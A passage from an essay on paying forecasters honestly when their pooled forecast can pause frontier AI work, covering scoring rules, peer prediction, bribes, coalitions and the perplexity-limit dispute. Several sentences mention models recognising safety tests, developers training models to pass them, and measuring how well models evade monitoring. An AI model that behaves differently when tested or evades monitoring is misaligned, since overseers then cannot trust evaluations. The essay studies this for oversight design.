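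A *later panel* could study all the evidence that emerged during the pause and estimate what the risk had been. If its estimates were right on average, the organisers could score the original forecasts against them, with no need for a and b. But its members would know that nothing had gone wrong, and they might also have read the original forecast. If two quiet years led them to put a 30% risk at 20% on average, the first panel would score best by reporting 20%. The organisers would also need a way to pay the later panel for honest answers, which is the original problem again. Unlike the other team in reciprocal scoring, though, the later panel could use evidence that didn't exist when the first panel reported.

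Safety tests seem the most practical choice. An outside laboratory could choose the tests at random from a large secret collection after forecasters had submitted their forecasts, so that the developer couldn't train the model for them. The tests still wouldn't show what a bigger model would do. They may also become less informative as models get better at recognising them. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects models' awareness of being tested to increase. If tests became less informative, a in the formula would fall, and organisers who used the old value would underestimate the risk.

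### The dispute over perplexity

A dispute in late 2026 shows how hard it is to find a measurement that stands in for danger. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki proposed that AI developers compare their models by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Developers would commit to common limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross each limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. The proposal is meant to limit development, not to pay forecasters, but both uses depend on who can change the measurement and how well it tracks the danger.

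Pachocki argues that surprising new abilities come mainly from better prediction. OpenAI published figures for 13 of its models, measured on text from its own codebase. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that the logarithm of perplexity has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. The limits OpenAI's leaders called for would also require safeguards before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

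Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's figures, but argued that perplexity has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. One is that it measures only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good results on tasks such as writing code.

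The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, in *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), reports Kaplan's comparisons of OpenAI models. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same pretraining results but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's overall measure of ability. GPT-4.5 did better than o3 in pretraining but scored 137, against 149 for o3. A limit on perplexity would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

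The relationship also changes over time. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that perplexity differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, despite large gains in ability. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* found that downloadable models with the same perplexity still improved over time, about half as fast as the best downloadable models did. Ivanov isn't sure that this applies to the leading companies' private models. If it does, a given perplexity signals more danger each year, and organisers who relied on old data would set a and b wrongly.

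Kaplan's second drawback is that developers could stay within the limit by making a model's perplexity look worse while leaving its real abilities almost unchanged. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. Such a model could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite. Auditors would notice that trick, but subtler ones might be hard to tell from ordinary changes in training.

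Even honest figures may not be comparable. Companies divide text into units called tokens, and perplexity usually measures how well a model predicts each one. Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI does. As Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, this lowers its models' perplexity and would make them look closer to any fixed limit. OpenAI staff replied that adjusting for the difference was not hard.

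The remaining drawback is that a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may carry a greater risk of AI acting against people's intentions. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports another of Anthropic's concerns, that companies could use the waiting time to find better training methods. Kaplan would also track how capable models are after all their training, how well they can evade monitoring and how much they speed up AI research.

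Perplexity would be an even worse proxy for paying forecasters. If the pause stopped the new model's training, nobody could measure that model's perplexity. The organisers could ask about an existing model instead, but the developer's employees might already know the answer.

Larsen and colleagues still favour a perplexity limit, partly because developers could amend the standard when someone found a way round it. The organisers of a forecasting panel would be less free to amend their proxy, because they have to choose it before the forecasters report. If they changed it afterwards, the payments would depend on something the forecasters had not been asked to predict.

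## How much payment it takes to outweigh a stake in the pause

The schemes described so far can work only if forecasters care about nothing but their payment. Suppose one forecaster works for the developer and owns $2 million of its shares, which would lose a quarter of their value if the work stopped. That forecaster has a $500,000 stake in keeping the work going. An adviser to a rival firm might have a similar stake in stopping it, and so might a campaigner for a pause, though the campaigner's stake is harder to express in dollars.

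Suppose the organisers have 25 forecasters and slow the work gradually as the pooled forecast rises. They do nothing at 10%, halve the work at 20% and stop it at 30%. Suppose also that everyone eventually learns whether the forecasts were right, and the organisers have $1 million to pay them, so each forecaster can earn up to $40,000 under the quadratic rule.

If all 25 believe the risk is 20%, the employee expects to lose $1,600 by reporting zero. That report lowers the average by 0.8 percentage points, so the organisers slow the work by 46% instead of 50%, which saves the employee $20,000. The rival's adviser can gain more by lying. The adviser expects to lose $25,600 by reporting 100%, but the organisers then slow the work by 66% instead of 50%, which is worth $80,000 to someone with an equal stake in a pause.

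### Why some lying always pays

Bigger payments would make these lies smaller without removing them. Under the quadratic rule, a lie one-tenth the size costs the forecaster one-hundredth as much but still brings one-tenth of the gain. A small enough lie therefore benefits the forecaster, however large the payments are.

Let c be the forecaster's stake, B the organisers' total budget, n the number of forecasters and k the rate at which the slowdown grows as the pooled forecast rises. The most profitable lie shifts the forecaster's report by ck/(2B), which changes the slowdown by ck²/(2nB).

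*Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives* (Wüthrich, York and Parkes, 2023) proves that no strictly proper payment rule can remove manipulation entirely unless the decision ignores the forecasts. A rule can heavily penalize small lies near one particular forecast, but no finite budget is enough to do this near every forecast. If a big lie is split into ten equal steps, the average step costs one-hundredth as much as the whole lie (averaging over lies in both directions) but moves the decision one-tenth as far. With enough steps, at least one of them must be profitable.

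They also prove a lower bound on the manipulation, which is the gap between the actual decision and the one that honest forecasts would have produced. For small stakes and a linear decision rule, and leaving out constants and a logarithm, the bound is

(total stake ÷ payment budget) × (slope² ÷ number of forecasters).

The second factor measures how sensitive the decision is to the reports. The bound is for the worst case. Whatever payments and decision rule the organisers choose, there is some combination of beliefs and stakes for which forecasters will manipulate the decision by at least this much in every equilibrium.

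Adding forecasters helps only if they don't bring stakes with them. Another 25 employees with the same shares would increase the total stake as fast as the number of forecasters. The total counts stakes in both directions, even though opposite lies can cancel out. If the employee and the rival's adviser had equal stakes and enough room to lie, they would shift the average by the same amount in opposite directions. The organisers can't rely on lies cancelling out, because they don't know how large the stakes are.

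### Gradual and sharp triggers

In the example, the slowdown rises from 0% to 100% over 20 percentage points, so the slope is 5. If it rose over two points, from 19% to 21%, the slope would be 50. The bound would then be 100 times as high, because it depends on the square of the slope.

Both versions satisfy the conditions of the theorem for this family of rules if there are at least 25 forecasters and the organisers count any report below 10% as 10% and any above 30% as 30%. With ten forecasters, the sharper rule is too steep for the theorem to apply, but the simple calculation with the quadratic rule still gives a factor of 100.

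The table uses that calculation to find the budget that would stop the employee from changing the slowdown by more than one percentage point. Wüthrich and colleagues assume that everyone sees the outcome whatever the decision. In their main example, a city asks experts about the risk of a severe storm before it builds flood barriers, which don't affect whether the storm comes. The last column covers a pause that hides the outcome. In that case, the AI panel would need something like the 2% lottery, which multiplies the payments by 50.

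| How the organisers respond | Budget if the outcome is always known | Largest possible payout with a 2% lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Slow the work gradually from 10% to 30% | $25 million | $1.25 billion |
| Slow the work gradually from 19% to 21% | $2.5 billion | $125 billion |
| Stop all work at 20% | No budget is enough | No budget is enough |

An AI developer or a government could perhaps pay $25 million for one important decision. The other sums are absurdly large to pay a single employee with $2 million in shares.

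The last row shows the trigger that most of the examples use. Suppose ten honest forecasts would average 20.1%. The employee can keep the work going by lowering their report by slightly more than one percentage point, which costs them about one ten-thousandth of the maximum payment. To outweigh a stake of $500,000, the maximum payment would have to be $5 billion per person. If the honest average were 20.01%, the maximum would have to be $500 billion.

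Wüthrich and colleagues show that if the intended decision jumps, the worst-case manipulation is at least one-sixteenth of the jump, no matter how large the budget or how small the stake. The organisers could secretly smooth the trigger, but then the decision would differ from the intended one even if everyone were honest.

A sharp threshold may be less vulnerable in practice than these results suggest, because the proof of the lower bound uses forecasters who know exactly what the others will report. Suppose the employee on the panel of ten thinks the average is equally likely to be anywhere from 10% to 30%. Lowering their report by one point then has a 0.5% chance of preventing the pause. Under the gradual rule, the same lie would reduce the slowdown by 0.5 percentage points, so the expected gain is the same. The sharp trigger is much more vulnerable only when forecasters know that the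 panel is close to the threshold.

The organisers should therefore keep reports secret until everyone has submitted one. If the forecasters are specialists who have already published their views, this will only partly work. Secrecy also conflicts with the advice to let forecasters share information so that unusual evidence isn't lost.

The drawback of a gradual response is that some work continues at forecasts that would have stopped it under the original trigger. If half a training run makes no sense, the organisers could instead make the chance of a full pause rise gradually with the forecast. At a pooled forecast of 25%, the work would have a one-in-four chance of going ahead. This would give the organisers some outcomes to score, but it would add a 6% risk of disaster, ten times what the 2% lottery adds when the risk is 30%.

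### Concentrating the payments

Organisers can get more from a fixed budget by penalising lies most heavily where they matter most. The *adaptive-payment mechanism* of Wüthrich and colleagues spreads half of the incentive evenly over all possible reports and concentrates the other half on reports that could change the decision. In the gradual example, where reports outside 10–30% count as 10% or 30%, a small lie inside that range lowers the forecaster's expected payment six times as much as the same lie outside it. The rule is still strictly proper for anyone without a stake.

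For the kind of gradual response in the example, they prove that no payment rule can do better by more than constant and logarithmic factors. But the constants are large. With a budget of $25 million, adaptive payments guarantee that the employee changes the slowdown by no more than 2.4 percentage points, while the lower bound for any payment rule is less than 0.0001 points. The theory shows how manipulation grows with the stake and the slope, but it is little help in predicting how much manipulation to expect. The guarantee also doesn't cover a trigger that jumps.

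The only test so far is a simulation based on small loans in Uganda. The researchers had asked villagers how likely 79 farmers were to repay loans of about $80, and 85% of the farmers repaid in full. They then simulated a lender who used such forecasts to set the size of each loan. With 500 forecasters per borrower, the lender earned 3.75 cents per dollar of the maximum loan, compared with 2 cents from lending the full amount to everyone. With ten, the lender earned slightly less than 2 cents, but ten were worthwhile if the lender adjusted loan sizes less sharply in response to the forecasts. The simulation assumed that everyone would be honest once the budget was high enough to prevent bribery, so it tested only whether the lender could afford that budget.

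### Why bribes are different

A bribe gives a forecaster a stake, but somebody has to pay for it. In the flood example, the city plans to spend between $30 million and $130 million, depending on the average forecast. A construction company earns 5% of what the city spends and can offer experts a share of that profit.

A small bribe raises the city's spending only slightly, but the company has to pay the expert a share of its profit on all the spending, including the $30 million or more the city would have spent anyway. If the experts' payments for accuracy are large enough, even the smallest bribe costs the company more than it brings in, so a rational company offers nothing. But when an expert already owns shares in the company, no one has to pay for the stake, so a small lie is always profitable.

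In this example, adaptive payments prevent bribes with a budget equal to $100 million divided by the number of experts. The budget is $5 million for 20 experts or $1 million for 100.

The result is much less useful for an AI pause, where a developer would bribe forecasters to let more of its work continue. The guarantee requires that some work always continues, and the formula gives no finite budget if forecasts can stop it completely. Suppose there are 25 forecasters, the organisers always allow at least 10% of the work, and a complete stop would cost the developer $1 billion. The formula then gives a budget of about $9.7 billion.

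The result also depends on the kind of bribe. If a developer could guess how much work honest forecasts would allow, it might offer to pay only for work beyond that amount. It would then not be paying for work it would have got anyway, so small bribes would be profitable again.

### Stakes when nobody learns the answer

Peer payments can be made without waiting for rare outcomes. *Peer-Prediction in the Presence of Outcome Dependent Lying Incentives* (Goel, Filos-Ratsikas and Faltings, 2020) examines how large these payments must be when people also have a stake in the result. In its example, customers report whether a web service was slow, and each receives a refund in proportion to the share of customers who complain. Nobody checks the complaints, so without another payment everyone gets the most money by complaining.

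The remedy is a version of the payments in *Peer Truth Serum*, which reward people more for agreeing on a rare answer than on a common one. If a person's report matches that of a randomly chosen colleague, the organisers pay

α × (1 ÷ the answer's usual share − 1),

where α sets the size of the payments and the usual share comes from other people's reports on many similar questions. If the reports differ, the person pays a fine of α.

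Suppose the panel from the peer prediction example consists of ten employees of the developer, each with the same $500,000 stake. In that example, when one panel member finds alarming evidence, the chance that a given colleague has also found some rises from 20% to 50%. If the organisers slow the work in proportion to the share of "alarm" reports, each such report costs every employee $50,000.

Honesty is an equilibrium if α is greater than R/(nδ). Here R is the stake, n is the number of forecasters and δ measures how strongly one person's evidence predicts another's. Among people who have found alarming evidence, "alarm" is 2.5 times as common as usual and "nothing" is 0.625 times as common, so δ is the difference between these, 1.875. This gives a minimum α of about $26,700.

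| Report | Payment if the colleague agrees | Payment if the colleague disagrees | Expected payment after finding an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Alarm" | $106,700 | −$26,700 | **$40,000** |
| "Nothing" | $6,700 | −$26,700 | −$10,000 |

The $50,000 difference equals what the employee would lose by raising the alarm, so any higher α makes honesty the better choice. The organisers would pay the whole panel only about $100,000 on average. This is far less than the $25 million in the earlier example because a forecaster with two possible answers can't tell a small lie, and because the work slows more gradually as the reports become more alarming.

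### When one report decides

Goel and colleagues report that results differ when the stake depends on a threshold, and they leave that case to later work. In the same panel, what forecasters know about each other is important, for example, if the work stops completely when at least three of the ten say "alarm".

An employee who has found alarming evidence, and knows nothing about the others' reports, thinks there is a 7.4% chance that exactly two colleagues will say "alarm". The employee's own report decides whether the work stops only in that case, so the expected loss from an honest report is about $37,000. This is less than under the gradual rule, and an α of about $20,000 is enough.

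Now suppose the employee learns that exactly two of the nine colleagues have said "alarm". An honest report will certainly cost the employee $500,000, and it is less likely to earn the reward for agreement because only two colleagues agree. The organisers would need an α of $3.6 million, and a matching "alarm" would pay $14.4 million. One leak can make the required payments 180 times as large.

Freeman, Lahaie and Pennock (2016), in *Crowdsourced Outcome Determination in Prediction Markets*, explain why every yes-or-no decision based on votes has this weakness. If everyone votes yes and then voters switch from yes to no, one at a time, one of those switches must reverse the decision. So there is always a set of votes in which one person controls the result.

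In their system, people bet on a question, and a group of arbiters, who may have bet themselves, then votes on the answer. The bets pay according to the share of arbiters who vote yes, so that no single arbiter controls the payout. With ten arbiters, one vote changes the value of a $1 bet by at most 10 cents. The arbiters also receive peer payments, set so that an arbiter who lies loses the same amount whichever answer is true.

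In both systems, the payment each person needs falls as the group grows, because each vote has less influence, but the total stays the same. For the panel of ten under the gradual rule, the average total is about $770,000 with Freeman and colleagues' formula and about $100,000 with Goel and colleagues' method. The first total is higher partly because Freeman and colleagues' system never fines anyone.

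Freeman and colleagues' method also needs the same detailed figures as the original form of peer prediction, and they work these out partly from the market's closing price. Goel and colleagues need only an estimate of δ and enough similar questions to calculate each answer's usual share, though few questions are similar to a trigger question. Under plausible assumptions, a betting market can fund the payments with trading fees of around 5%, but a panel has no such income.

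### An honest minority

The employees would still be better off if they all said "nothing", because then nobody would lose anything. Honest reports slow the work by an average of 20%, so each employee loses $100,000 and receives about $10,000 in peer payments. Goel and colleagues prove that whenever universal lying is an equilibrium, the organisers can't make honesty pay more than lying without spending more than the largest total refund.

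Peer payments can, however, stop universal lying from being an equilibrium if a few forecasters are honest whatever the payment. The organisers don't need to know who they are, and the other forecasters only need to believe they exist. Suppose 20% of forecasters are always honest and the rest always say "nothing". An "alarm" is then so rare that agreeing on one pays 24 times α. With α just above $32,000, an employee who has found alarming evidence does better by reporting it than by saying "nothing".

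Raising the alarm is risky, though. The employee has a 10% chance of earning about $770,000 and a 90% chance of paying a $32,000 fine, as well as losing $50,000 on their shares. Goel and colleagues assume that people care only about the average payoff, but a cautious employee might well stay silent, particularly if the employer could find out who had raised the alarm.

Goel and colleagues tested the cost of their method with real measurements of 5,825 web services by 339 users. They treated the measurements as private evidence and simulated what the service would pay in refunds and peer payments. With about 40 users per service, the total was close to what the service would have paid if everyone had been honest without a reward. But the simulation assumed that most users would respond to the payments as the theory predicts, so it doesn't show whether real people would.

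Goel and colleagues also assume that everyone gains from the same lie. They leave open what happens when people have opposing interests, as on a panel with both shareholders and campaigners.

### Making the stake smaller

The lower bound depends on the ratio of stake to budget, so halving the stakes helps as much as doubling the payments. Freeman and colleagues limit how much any arbiter can bet, because without a limit no fixed payment would always be enough. They also suggest choosing the arbiters after betting has closed, so that nobody can build up a large bet on a question they know they will judge. Panel organisers could likewise choose forecasters at random from a large group and ban them from trading the developer's shares.

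Compensating the employee could be cheaper still. If the organisers promised to cover any loss in the value of the employee's shares caused by the pause, the employee would have no financial reason to prevent the pause. That would cost at most $500,000, compared with the $25 million needed to outweigh the same stake. The organisers would have to estimate the loss accurately, since any error would leave the employee with a smaller stake for or against the pause. They also couldn't do this for a founder with billions of dollars in shares.

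Excluding people with large stakes would be simpler, but they are often the ones who have seen the confidential test results. No organiser could pay enough to outweigh the stake of a campaigner who thinks a pause would save a million lives.

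## How coalitions of interested forecasters defeat each mechanism

The budgets in the previous section assume that everyone with a stake acts alone. A *coalition*, meaning a group of forecasters who agree on what to report, can do more damage with the same stakes. (The numerical examples in this section are original calculations unless the text credits a source.)

Suppose a panel of 25 has a budget of $25 million, its forecasts slow the work gradually between 10% and 30%, and everyone will see the outcome. All 25 believe the risk is 20%, but four are employees who would each lose $500,000 from a full stop. Acting alone, each employee does best by reporting 15%, and together they reduce the slowdown from 50% to 46%. If the four agree to maximise their joint gain, they all report zero and the slowdown falls to 34%, which is four times the distortion they cause when acting separately. Compared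 with reporting 20%, each gives up $40,000 in expected payments and saves $80,000 on their shares.

The agreement is fragile because any member could gain $22,500 by going back to 15% while the other three kept their word. A *side payment* can keep members in the agreement by making up for their lower forecasting rewards with money or favours, such as a bonus from the employer for reporting zero.

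### What kind of coalition?

Jurca and Faltings classify coalitions by whether all the forecasters collude or only some, whether the colluders must all follow the same strategy (such as "always say negative") or can each have a different one, and whether they can make side payments.

| Who colludes | Strategies | Side payments | What the organisers can achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | The same | No | Honesty as the only equilibrium, given at least four reports |
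| Everyone | Different | No | Honesty as an equilibrium that no other beats for everyone |
| Some | The same | No | A solution in every simulated case, but no proof |
| Some | Different | No | Usually, honesty as each colluder's best choice if at most half collude |
| Some | Different | Yes | Honesty as the coalition's best choice, at a cost that climbs steeply past half |
| Everyone | Different | Yes | Nothing |

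The last row holds because, if all the forecasters collude and can share the money, they choose whichever set of reports earns the largest total and divide the money among themselves. The organisers have no honest report to compare with, so they can't make that total depend on the truth.

The results without side payments also assume that the colluders make their plan before they see any evidence. Jurca and Faltings prove that if they compare evidence first, no payment scheme can strictly reward honesty. Suppose Alice, the customer rating her plumber, learns that two of the three other reports will be positive. Her payment then depends only on what she reports, so if "positive" pays more, it pays more whether her plumber did good work or bad.

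This is a problem for a safety panel, whose members may need to discuss their evidence. Reciprocal scoring partly avoids it, because forecasters can talk within their own team, though not to the other team. It works only while neither team knows what the other will report.

### Paying more for near-agreement

In the original plumber example, customers who all said "negative" earned $2.62 each, more than honest customers earned. Jurca and Faltings remove this incentive by comparing each report with three others and paying most when exactly one of the three disagrees with it. The payments below come from their formula, under which honesty earns at least $1 more than lying.

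| Report | No other report is positive | One is positive | Two are positive | All three are positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Negative" | $0 | $12.37 | $0 | A few cents |
| "Positive" | A few cents | $0 | $6.29 | $0 |

If all four customers give the same answer, whether "negative" or "positive", nobody earns anything, and anyone who switches gets a few cents. Honest customers do better because even good plumbers occasionally fail. After good work, Alice thinks there is a 24% chance that exactly two of the other three will be satisfied, so "positive" earns an expected $1.48 and "negative" earns $0.48. After bad work, "negative" earns an expected $2.84 and "positive" earns $0.73. Honest customers average $1.82, compared with about $1.40 under the simpler scheme.

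The scheme needs at least four reports. A "negative" report has to pay more than a "positive" one when some number of the other reports are positive, and less when some higher number are. To avoid rewarding unanimity, both numbers must be above zero and below the total number of other reports, so there must be at least three others.

Jurca and Faltings also consider a coalition of three customers and a fourth who is always honest. They pay the few cents for unanimous agreement instead of for opposing it, and state that honesty is then the only equilibrium for the coalition. But the payments in the table contradict this. If the three colluders always say "negative", the honest customer says "positive" 75% of the time, which creates the single disagreement that the scheme rewards, and each colluder then collects $12.37. Each colluder averages $9.28, about five times what honesty pays, and none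 of them gains by switching.

Another of their payment tables protects four customers against collusion by any two of them. It makes honesty worth $1 more than lying whatever the other colluder reports, and costs about $1.25 per honest report. In simulations of 5,000 random problems, this kind of protection cost almost nothing while fewer than a third of the reporters colluded, then became exponentially more expensive as that share grew. Once more than half collude, no payments can make honesty each colluder's best choice regardless of what the others do.

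*Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett, 2016) leaves the dishonest equilibria in place but makes honesty pay more than any of them. Its mechanism scores each person's report against everyone else's, and the proof also covers people who choose their answers partly at random. A coalition that plans before seeing any evidence therefore has no financial reason to prefer a lie. The proof is limited to two possible signals, and it doesn't cover people who compare evidence or pay each other.

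### Why a stake makes side payments normal

Jurca and Faltings treat side payments as unusual because online reviewers would have to send each other tiny sums, and many websites reward them with points they can't transfer. The main exception is one person who controls several accounts and cares only about their combined reward.

Forecasters who collude on a panel that can stop a major AI project could probably be compensated for the forecasting pay they give up. An employer can reward its staff with bonuses or promotions, and a campaign group or its donors can offer grants and jobs. Colluders who own the same shares may not need to pay each other, since each of them recovers the lost forecasting pay when the share price holds up.

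Side payments undermine the result that a few honest forecasters can stop everyone else from lying, because Goel and colleagues assume that forecasters can't transfer money to each other. In the earlier example, each alarm cost every employee $50,000, and the peer payments just covered one person's loss. If eight of the ten panellists are employees acting together, one alarm costs them $400,000 in total, so they would be willing to pay a wavering colleague to stay quiet. For a lone alarm to benefit the group as a whole, the peer payments would have to be at least eight times as large.

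In theory, the organisers can still defeat a coalition that includes everyone but one honest person, even if they don't know who that person is. Jurca and Faltings choose the payments so that the coalition's total income is a proper score for predicting the honest person's report. The coalition then earns most by reporting its evidence accurately, however it divides the money.

Making it unprofitable for a coalition to lie can be very expensive. Suppose three colluding customers have hired the same plumber. If two of them received good work, they expect a fourth customer to be satisfied 86% of the time. If all three did, they expect 90%. Under the quadratic rule, claiming that all three received good work when only two did reduces their joint score by only 0.0017. To make that lie cost them $1, the organisers would need to offer a maximum joint payment of about $600. To offset a joint stake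 of $400,000, the organisers would need to offer about $240 million.

Whoever designs the payments would also have to know the coalition's size, because payments designed for one size may not stop a smaller group. Jurca and Faltings think this matters little in practice, since the smaller group would be lying based on incomplete evidence.

Keeping reports secret is a cheaper defense against an employer who pays forecasters a bonus for reporting what it wants. If forecasters can't prove what they reported, the employer can't tell who earned the bonus. Under the quadratic rule, though, anyone who knows the outcome can work out a forecaster's report from their payment, to within rounding. Paying forecasters in chances to win a fixed prize would hide the report, because winning or losing reveals little about it. But a forecaster could still prove what they reported by filming their screen as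 they submitted it.

### Blocs in peer prediction and the truth serum

Colluders can still profit from blind agreement under Dasgupta and Ghosh's method, which asks many questions to prevent this. They can draw up a random list in advance that labels half the projects dangerous, and all report from it. Like forecasters who repeat each project's reputation, they earn $0.50 on average, compared with $0.18 for honest customers in the plumber example. The colluders can put the project they care about in whichever half suits them.

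Random pairing helps to deter collusion. In the picture-labelling game that Lehmann describes, the designers matched players at random for each picture and banned some words to try to prevent it. If four of ten forecasters use a secret list and the organisers pair people at random, a colluder has a one-in-three chance of meeting another colluder and earns $0.17 on average, slightly less than if everyone were honest. With five colluders, the average rises to $0.22 and the list is profitable again.

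*Information Elicitation from Rowdy Crowds*, by Schoenebeck, Yu and Zhang (2021), presents a method for eliciting information when some participants want to sabotage the system and may work together. The method learns from the reports how honest answers relate to each other, using statistics that a limited number of hostile reports can't distort much. Self-interested forecasters therefore still have a reason to be honest, particularly when there are many people and questions. The method doesn't make hostile forecasters honest, so the organisers still have to prevent hostile reports from determining whether a pause is triggered.

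*The truth serum* can reward a bloc for changing the result. Suppose 100 people answer whether the risk is above 20%, and the work stops if at least half say "yes". If everyone is honest, 40 say "yes". All 100 know this and predict 40%, so everyone scores zero.

Now suppose 20 campaigners, eight of whom would honestly have said "yes", all agree to say "yes" and to predict a "yes" share of 52%. Of the other 80 people, 32 say "yes" and 48 say "no", and all of them still predict 40%. The actual share is 52% and the geometric mean of the predictions is 42%, so each campaigner scores log(0.52 ÷ 0.42), or about 0.21. With a weight of 1 on the prediction score, those points come from the people who honestly said "no", who each lose about 0.21. The bloc has also started a pause that honest answers would not have started.

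Twenty employees who all said "no" would profit too. They would lower the share of "yes" answers to 32% and earn 0.10 each. If the other respondents correctly predicted how the bloc would answer, its profit would disappear, but its answers would still count towards the trigger.

Side payments also let a bloc gain from one member's deliberately bad prediction. Suppose the prediction score has a weight of only a quarter, and one campaigner predicts that 1% will say "yes". This lowers the geometric mean of the predictions, which makes the actual share of "yes" answers look more surprising. The campaigner loses 0.43, but the bloc's answer scores rise by a total of 0.79, which is enough to compensate the campaigner.

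The organisers could remove these profits by scoring each person's answer only against the answers of people with other affiliations. Of the 80 people outside the campaign, 40% say "yes", exactly the share those 80 predicted, so each campaigner's answer scores zero. But the campaigners' 20 votes still count, and the organisers have to know who the campaigners are.

### Capturing the other team's median

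A bloc in a reciprocal scoring panel can also corrupt the forecasts of people who never joined it. Suppose six honest forecasters on a panel of ten believe the risk is 30%, and four employees have agreed to report 5%. If the six report their beliefs, the average is 20% and the work stops.

The organisers randomly divide the ten forecasters into two teams of five and pay everyone for coming close to the other team's median. An honest forecaster who knows about the bloc thinks there is a 36% chance that the other team includes at least three employees. Its median is 5% if it does and 30% if it doesn't. Under a quadratic payment, the honest forecaster's best report is therefore the expected median, 21%.

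The honest people on the other team will reason the same way and lower their reports too, so the best report becomes even lower. If the honest people care only about the payment, they keep lowering their reports until all ten people report 5%. If they give equal weight to the truth and to matching the other team, they report about 23%, the average is 16%, and the work continues.

Larger teams make random assignment safer. If 40 of 100 forecasters collude, the chance that colluders form a majority of the other team is under 2%. Lehmann thinks collusion is probably harder in groups.

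On a small panel, the organisers should deliberately spread the employees across teams. With two employees on each team of five, they never have a majority. If the three honest members of each team report 30%, the median is 30%, and nobody gains by copying the employees. But two false reports can shift the median when the honest members disagree. If the honest reports are 20%, 30% and 40%, adding two reports of 5% lowers the median from 30% to 20%.

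Hiding the reference reports is necessary but doesn't solve this problem. The honest forecasters in the example haven't seen the other team's reports, and lower their own only because they expect a bloc. A rumour of a bloc could have the same effect.

### The last word in a self-resolving market

The weak point of a self-resolving market is the flat fee for the last few people, because a false report costs them nothing.

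Suppose the market stands at 40% when an employee makes the final report and lowers it to 5%. The employee gets the usual fee, avoids the pause and keeps the $500,000. The forecaster who had raised the market from 18% to 40% would have earned 0.13 if the final report had been 40%, but now loses 0.26. If earlier forecasters think there is a 20% chance that this will happen, they expect the final report to average 33%, so they do best by reporting 33% even if they believe 40%.

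Closing the market at random provides some protection. In the earlier example, each forecaster had a 60% chance of being scored. The employee therefore risks a penalty, but the penalty deters a false forecast only if it is large enough to outweigh the employee's stake. A coalition with several places in the market can also have later members support an earlier member's false forecast.

Putting trusted people in the final places would remove this danger. Srinivasan and colleagues also recommend averaging several reference reports, mainly to protect forecasters from the mistakes of uninformed participants. If nine of the final ten forecasters say 40% and the last says 5%, the average is 36.5%. The organisers would need to use this average for the trigger as well as the payments.

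Another option is to run two markets that can't see each other and score each against the other. A coalition would then have to influence both. But each price reflects only half of the evidence, and forecasters may lean towards what everyone already believed unless the other market contains enough independent information.

The safest version depends on the trusted people at the end having no stake of their own and knowing enough to recognise a false report. Such people are hard to find when most experts on a new AI system work for its developer.

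### When the tester joins

Scoring against a proxy protects forecasters from each other's lies, but not from manipulation by whoever produces the result. Suppose the laboratory running the safety test secretly arranges with four employees for the model to pass. The six honest forecasters believe the risk of disaster is 30%, so with the failure rates from the earlier example, they predict a 31% chance that the model will fail the test.

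The four employees predict 10%, which implies no risk of disaster. When the model passes, they earn 0.99 each, while the honest forecasters earn 0.90. The average forecast is 22.6%, which converts to a risk of 18%, and the work continues. The colluders have earned more for accuracy, and their track records will look better than those of the honest six.

The organisers can make this harder by choosing the laboratory at random after the forecasts are in, or by having two laboratories run the same test. Neither precaution helps if the developer has trained the model to pass.

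### Joint profits when the outcome is known

Even payments based on real outcomes leave room for collusion. Chun and Shachter (2011), in *Strictly Proper Mechanisms with Cooperating Players*, showed that forecasters with different beliefs can guarantee themselves a higher total payment by coordinating their reports. For example, if one believes 20% and another 40%, and the organisers use the quadratic rule, both can report 30% and raise their combined payment by the same amount whether or not the event happens.

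| Reports | Joint payment if the disaster happens | Joint payment if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 20% and 40% | 1.00 | 1.80 |
| 30% and 30% | 1.02 | 1.82 |

If both forecasters report 30%, they gain 0.02 whatever happens. An outsider could arrange this for a share of the profit without knowing anything about AI. The average forecast stays the same, so it still triggers a pause in the same cases, but the people running the scheme no longer know which forecaster was more worried. Track records become less useful, and a scheme that weights forecasters unequally would produce a different result.

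In *Strictly Proper Contract Functions Can Be Arbitrage-Free* (2022), Neyman and Roughgarden found a strictly proper scheme without this loophole, after partial results by Freeman, Pennock and others in 2020. A coalition's total payment depends only on the average of its reports, and changing that average lowers the total for at least one outcome, so the colluders can't guarantee themselves a profit from the payments alone.

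This would suit a panel that uses the average, but the payments still depend on an outcome, which the organisers would have to get from something like the 2% lottery. The scheme also doesn't remove a forecaster's stake in the pause. The four employees at the start of this section accepted lower payments to protect their shares, and weren't trying to profit from the scoring rule.

### Token votes on Polymarket

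On Polymarket, an online betting market, people with a stake in the answer can decide it. Disputed bets go to UMA, a system in which the owners of a cryptocurrency vote. DL News explains that votes stay hidden until polling ends and that voters in the minority pay a penalty, so the system rewards agreement, much like simple peer prediction. *SoK* (2025), a survey of these markets, notes that voters have an incentive to follow the majority they expect. This often produces the right answer because the truth is everyone's obvious choice, but voters may be afraid to choose it if large owners support something else.

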